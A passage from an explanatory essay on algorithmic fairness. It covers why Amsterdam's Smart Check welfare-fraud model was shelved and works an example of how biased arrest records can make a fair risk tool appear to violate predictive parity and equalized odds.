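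The theorems do not explain why Smart Check failed either, because Amsterdam had tried to meet one fairness criterion, which is always possible in principle. The correction did not carry over to new applicants. Between June and August 2023, the city used the retrained model on every new application. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, but did not find faulty applications at a noticeably better rate than caseworkers had. The city shelved it in November 2023.

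In March 2022, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates had told the city to stop the experiment for a different reason, which was that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The committee argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. This objection would apply even to a model that satisfied every statistical criterion. The researcher Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, likewise suggests that it might be better to concentrate on preventing fraud.

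### When the records are wrong

All of these figures treat a recorded outcome as the truth. In Broward that outcome is an arrest, and in Amsterdam it is an official's judgement that an application needed investigation, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If officials had been quicker to see problems in migrants' applications, the model would have learned to do the same, and a test against those judgements would have counted some of its mistakes as correct.

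Biased records can also make a fair tool look unfair. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in each of two groups reoffend. A tool flags 30 of the 40 and 15 of the other 60 in both groups, so its real error rates are equal. The police arrest 36 of the reoffenders in group A but only 20 in group B, and flagged and unflagged reoffenders are equally likely to escape arrest. An auditor who relies on arrests will find the following:

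| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 36% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 27/45 (60%) | 15/45 (33%) |
| False positive rate | 18/64 (28%) | 30/80 (38%) |
| False negative rate | 9/36 (25%) | 5/20 (25%) |

The tool appears to violate both predictive parity and equalized odds. Trying to equalize the recorded rates would make it treat the groups differently, when it had been treating them alike.

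The recorded false positive rate is too high for both groups, because it counts some people who reoffended without being arrested as wrongly flagged. It is especially inflated for group B, where more reoffenders escaped arrest. If the police in Broward caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, the real gap in false positive rates was probably wider than the one ProPublica reported. Wrongful arrests could also hide part of the gap, since a mistaken high rating followed by a mistaken arrest is recorded as a correct prediction.

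Better records are possible, but collecting them can burden the people investigated. Amsterdam could have investigated a random sample of applications, regardless of the model's output or a caseworker's judgment, to estimate how common errors were in each group. But the city would have had to demand bank statements from people nobody suspected, and it had started the project partly to reduce such demands.
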